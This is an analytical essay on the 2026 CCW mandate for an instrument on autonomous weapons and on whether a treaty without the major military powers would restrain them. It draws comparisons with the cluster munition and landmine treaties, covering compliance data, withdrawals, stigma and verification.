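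They left with an instruction to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028. The experts will work on it through 2027 and report in 2028, so next year will bring more talks instead of the finished draft the seven had wanted. States have not decided whether the instrument will be binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, read the instruction fairly generously in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying the work should establish which weapons the laws of war forbid and which they allow subject to regulation. That sounds rather like prohibitions and restrictions, but a delegation that disputes his reading can point out that states took those words out.

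### Reactions, and the missing host

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that it could also be seen as falling short. Few campaigners considered it a significant achievement. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that left the outcome open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources", but states accepted one.

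Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, drew the most direct conclusion in the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), urging frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The wording suggests the General Assembly more than a conference on the Oslo model, though he did not say which he meant.

Rauf was more cautious. He thought the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave, but that whether they did would depend on what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028 and, if it produced little, on their political will. If he is right, governments may not decide until 2028. That would depart from the precedent, since in 2006 Norway did not wait to see what further CCW talks would produce.

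By early December 2026 no government appears to have offered to host negotiations, as Norway did for cluster munitions. Austria would be the obvious candidate, since it hosted the Vienna conference, initiated the first General Assembly resolution and helped to lead both the landmine and the cluster munitions negotiations. But it was also one of the four governments that gave way in Geneva on the last night.

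## Would a treaty without the major military powers restrain autonomous weapons?

Such a treaty would probably restrain the states that joined. Its effect on other states would depend on how far it stigmatised the weapons. The evidence from the two older treaties is mixed, and much of it since 2022 is discouraging. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an army has used an autonomous weapon, so these weapons would also be harder to stigmatise than cluster bombs.

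### What members and non-members did

The Cluster Munition Coalition tracks every country's behaviour in an annual report, the *Cluster Munition Monitor*. Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributed to the latest edition, says there has been no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the treaty in 2008. (Campaigners compile the report and want the treaty to look effective, but they also publish a good deal that makes it look weak.)

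| | 112 parties | States outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Use, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | None confirmed | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| New production, same period | None confirmed | Evidence in nine countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia |
| Stockpiles | All declared stocks destroyed | 48 countries thought to hold them in 2025 |

Mali is a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions were used in the north of the country in May 2026, but the researchers could not establish who was responsible.

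Members of the cluster munitions treaty gave up substantial arsenals. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), 42 countries destroyed 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Germany destroyed 573,700 of the munitions and Britain, which had used them in Iraq in 2003, destroyed 190,832, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*.

Countries outside the treaty held most of the world's stock, though. The coalition estimates that 94 countries held more than a billion submunitions before the effort to ban them began, so the parties have destroyed less than a fifth of that total. In 2011 the United States alone reported more than six million cluster munitions, about four times as many as all the parties have destroyed.

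Recorded cluster munition casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, and 927 of the 2025 casualties were in Ukraine. Attacks caused 946 of the 1,063, all in Myanmar and Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Unexploded submunitions caused the rest. Neither Myanmar nor Ukraine has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

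### Did stigma reach the outsiders?

For some years, the cluster munitions treaty seemed to restrain even countries that had not joined it, including the United States, Singapore and Israel. The United States last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007, and its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them in 2016. Singapore's only producer stopped in 2015, and its president told campaigners that this was partly because investors kept asking about the weapons. The Israeli company Elbit confirmed in 2020 that it had also stopped making them.

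Denials are another sign, because governments do not usually deny things they think other governments will accept. Myanmar's government insists that its locally made bomb is not a cluster munition, and some countries accused of supplying cluster munitions to Ukraine have vehemently denied it. The Cluster Munition Coalition also points out that nobody has reported cluster munitions in the recent fighting in Sudan and Yemen. This is weaker evidence, since the armies there may have had other reasons not to use them.

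The United States behaved similarly with landmines. It never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), it produced no new mines, used them in only one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. This is probably the best example of restraint by a major power outside either treaty. It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because President Clinton had championed a ban before the treaty existed.

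Much of this restraint has since disappeared. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine: three of artillery shells, two of ballistic missiles and two whose contents it did not specify. Leaders of 22 countries expressed concern, but the transfers continued. In July 2025 a House committee voted 42 to 15 against prohibiting further transfers. That September the Pentagon signed a contract under which Israel would produce cluster munitions for it over three years, and in December the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, lifted the geographic limits on American landmine use.

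Later that month the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster munitions treaty, joined only by Russia. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine, using Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria is a party to the treaty, which bans members from transferring the weapons or helping others do so.

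That UN resolution still passed with 138 votes, 25 of them from countries outside the treaty. Votes like these are a poor guide to how countries behave. China voted for the 2024 resolution, and the researchers have since found evidence of new production there.

Stigma seems to have made cluster munitions a political liability, which has some value in peacetime. It has not stopped governments that are at war, or arming a country at war, from deciding that the weapons are worth the political damage.

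### Members that left

The treaties also lost members in 2025, when their first withdrawals took effect:

| Treaty | Country | Notified the UN | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Lithuania | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
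| Mine Ban Treaty | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson confirms that the three Baltic withdrawals were complete by the end of 2025. The dates for Finland and Poland are when their withdrawals were due to take effect, six months after each government gave notice.

Lithuania, which withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, had never used, produced or stockpiled the weapons and was the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting the treaty, in 2015. In its withdrawal notice, it said that Russia was using cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, that no other state in its region had followed it in joining the treaty, and that it now needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". At least 47 states expressed regret or concern about the withdrawal.

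Ukraine is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, which does not let a state at war withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and that December the other members declared that suspension is not allowed either. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing landmines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines in 2025, the most since 2020.

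The five countries that left the 166-member landmine treaty all border Russia, which joined neither that treaty nor the one on cluster munitions. Staying in had therefore become harder for them than for members such as Mexico and New Zealand. Members near Russia would face a similar difficulty under an autonomous weapons treaty, and perhaps a greater one, because these weapons look more useful to a small army than landmines do.

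### Fighting alongside non-members

Many members of the cluster munitions treaty are American allies, and Article 21 was written for them. It allows members to "engage in military cooperation and operations" with states that might use cluster munitions. Article 1 forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to use these weapons, and Article 21 also requires members to discourage their use.

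Governments disagree about whether the ban on assistance still applies during joint operations. At least 38 parties and signatories hold that it does, while Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan think that Article 21 can override it. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected in 2009 that wide loopholes would let states "load and prime the gun, so long as they didn't pull the trigger" (Common Dreams, 2009).

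Germany is among the 38, but American shells bound for Ukraine came from a depot in Miesau, on its territory. Article 21 has also weakened the condemnation that is supposed to create stigma. Before the treaty's 2021 review conference, Lithuania and the four governments that read the article loosely relied on it to argue against condemning new use unequivocally.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would need a similar clause if NATO members were to join, and the clause would have to cover more because allies share surveillance data and software as well as bases. Drone footage from a state in the treaty could help the weapon of an ally outside it recognise targets, and the state that supplied the footage might not know.

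### What could an outside observer check?

The cluster munitions treaty defines the weapon by its construction, as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts a sensor-guided munition only if it contains fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

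An expert with an unfired shell can count and weigh its submunitions. The US Army, for instance, has chosen a new shell, the XM1208, which releases nine. That is within the treaty's limit, but the shell must also meet four other conditions, and the Cluster Munition Coalition warns that some of the American replacements may still be cluster munitions under the treaty.

The definition also does not depend on claims about performance. The Pentagon puts the failure rate of the submunitions it sent to Ukraine at under 2.35 per cent, but the test data are classified, and older data show 6 to 14 per cent. The treaty bans the shells at any of these rates, so nobody has to settle which is correct.

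A small attack drone with a camera, a processor and an explosive charge might have two modes. In one, the software marks a vehicle on a screen and an operator must approve the strike. In the other, the drone selects and attacks the vehicle without an operator's approval. Only the second mode makes the drone an autonomous weapons system. A software update could add that mode overnight, and an operator might be able to turn it on with a switch.

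Investigators who found a drone's wreckage could identify its camera and processor. If the memory survived, they might also recover the software and show that the drone could attack by itself. They would still not know whether someone had approved the strike. The control station's records might show that, but the army that launched the drone would have them. A drone with no radio receiver would be more suspicious, although an operator could have chosen its target before launch.

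Cluster munitions leave much better evidence than autonomous weapons do. In May 2025 Ukrainian soldiers posted photographs of an unexploded submunition with Korean lettering on it, and a researcher in South Korea identified it as North Korean. That was the first public evidence that North Korea made and exported cluster munitions. An attack by an autonomous drone might leave nothing to distinguish it from an attack by a remotely piloted one.

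The difficulty of proving that a weapon acted autonomously matters more for states outside a treaty than for its members. Members could agree to preserve control records, let inspectors test their drones, or publish their rules for approving strikes, although the cluster munitions treaty relies mostly on self-reporting and only about half its parties regularly file their annual reports. States outside the treaty would have agreed to none of these measures. Stigma is supposed to restrain them, but that requires someone to catch them using the weapons, and a government accused of doing so could reply that a soldier had approved the strike.

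A member of an autonomous weapons treaty could prepare to break it without any visible violation. Lithuania still had to obtain cluster munitions after leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whereas an army with thousands of human-controlled drones might need only new software to make them autonomous.

### Usefulness and visible harm

Armies also have stronger reasons to want autonomous weapons than cluster munitions. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists several in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. The weapons can keep working when the enemy jams radio links, go where commanders would not risk soldiers, and make up for a shortage of troops. If they are cheap, losing them hardly matters. He adds that they are already in use in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Britain could give up cluster bombs in 2008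 because it had other ways of attacking the same targets, but a force whose drones keep losing contact with their operators has fewer alternatives.

The technology in autonomous weapons is also harder to separate from civilian products. Submunitions have no civilian market, so an investor can refuse to fund a company that makes them. But farmers and film crews also buy the cameras, processors and image-recognition software used in autonomous drones. Investors who avoided every supplier of these parts would have to avoid much of the electronics industry, so the pressure that worked on Singapore's manufacturer is difficult to repeat.

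Campaigners also have no equivalent of southern Lebanon in 2006. There appears to be no count of civilians harmed by autonomous weapons comparable to the count for cluster munitions, which recorded 1,063 casualties in 2025. This is partly because investigators can record that a drone killed a family without being able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or the weapon's software selected the target.

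### Rosert and Sauer's alternative

A weapon can be banned even if it has caused no visible harm, as blinding lasers were. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compares the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against lasers and landmines. It examines how each campaign described the problem, whom it enlisted and which forum it chose.

In their account, campaigns do best with simple, concrete and emotional arguments. Blinding lasers were new, but everyone could imagine going blind, and the Red Cross could explain that the injury was permanent and untreatable. Autonomy is more abstract, and it is less clear that autonomous weapons break the laws of war. The campaign had nonetheless reused the argument against landmines and cluster munitions, that the weapon cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. Engineers can answer that argument by building better sensors,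 but they could not have made blinding less permanent by improving the laser.

Rosert and Sauer recommend three changes. Campaigners should argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. They should ask for a duty to keep weapons under human control rather than for a ban. They should also stay in the CCW and press for majority voting there.

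The campaign has made some progress towards a duty of human control. By 2022 Human Rights Watch was asking for bans on some autonomous weapons and positive obligations on all the rest, and the experts' text of September 2026 also calls for human control. The campaign has made less progress on dignity, since that text no longer refers to ethics. Majority voting would be hard to introduce because the states with a veto would have to give it up or be outmanoeuvred. The conference that a majority can call under Article 8 is the closest to majority voting.

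None of this makes a treaty easier to verify. A duty of human control may even be harder to check than a ban, since an observer would have to judge whether there was an operator and how carefully that operator considered each strike.

### Developers at the table

Russia and the United States want to keep the subject in the CCW. The main argument for this is that the states developing autonomous weapons must take part in writing the rules. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are all CCW parties, and a treaty written without them might bind none of the armies most likely to use these weapons on a large scale. Russia and the United States also dispute that the weapons are as dangerous as campaigners think. Human Rights Watch reported that at the July 2022 talks Russia called discussion of the risks "emotional", and that Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous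 weapons could reduce civilian casualties and remain under human control.

The argument that a treaty needs the major military powers is stronger for autonomous weapons than it was for cluster munitions. Researchers could study the M-85's failures in Lebanon without Israel's help, but only the developers of autonomous weapons can show how their software works or who approved a strike. The argument would be stronger still if their participation had led to agreement, but after twelve years of talks with the developers present, the CCW has yet to open negotiations on a binding text.

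Human Rights Watch replies that independent processes have included many states that had weapons to give up, since more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process. The coalition's figures are consistent with this. Of about 95 countries known to have held cluster munitions, 42 became parties and four more signed. Human Rights Watch also argues that a treaty sets a standard by which people can judge the states that stay out.

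The Oslo treaty on cluster munitions mattered militarily because Britain, France and Germany accepted it. Equivalent states are hard to find today for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 Britain was reportedly resisting binding rules on these weapons, and France and Germany wanted something weaker than a fully binding protocol. A treaty that none of them joined would cover far less of the relevant weaponry than the cluster munitions treaty did.

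Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons themselves threaten security, because they could start an arms race and spread to groups with little regard for the law. It wants negotiators to have enough time to consider security concerns along with humanitarian ones. This answers the complaint that an independent process would ignore security, but it doesn't address Lithuania's concern when it left the cluster munitions convention, which was what happens if a country near Russia gives up a weapon that Russia keeps.

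Blanchard thinks governments have wrongly treated the question as a choice between a treaty and no treaty. He and a colleague at the Stockholm institute found policymakers weighing many other options, including political declarations and guidance on existing law. Some want a comprehensive agreement and fear that a modest one would rule out anything better, while others would accept a modest one now and build on it. He suggests that states may agree on more than they realise, but concedes that the variety of views could equally make agreement harder.

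The clear advantage of softer commitments is that the United States might accept them, but American landmine policy suggests they might not last long. President Biden restricted the use of mines in 2022, and Hegseth cancelled the restrictions with a memo three years later. The Baltic states were bound by a treaty and had to withdraw publicly and wait six months before they too were free to use mines.
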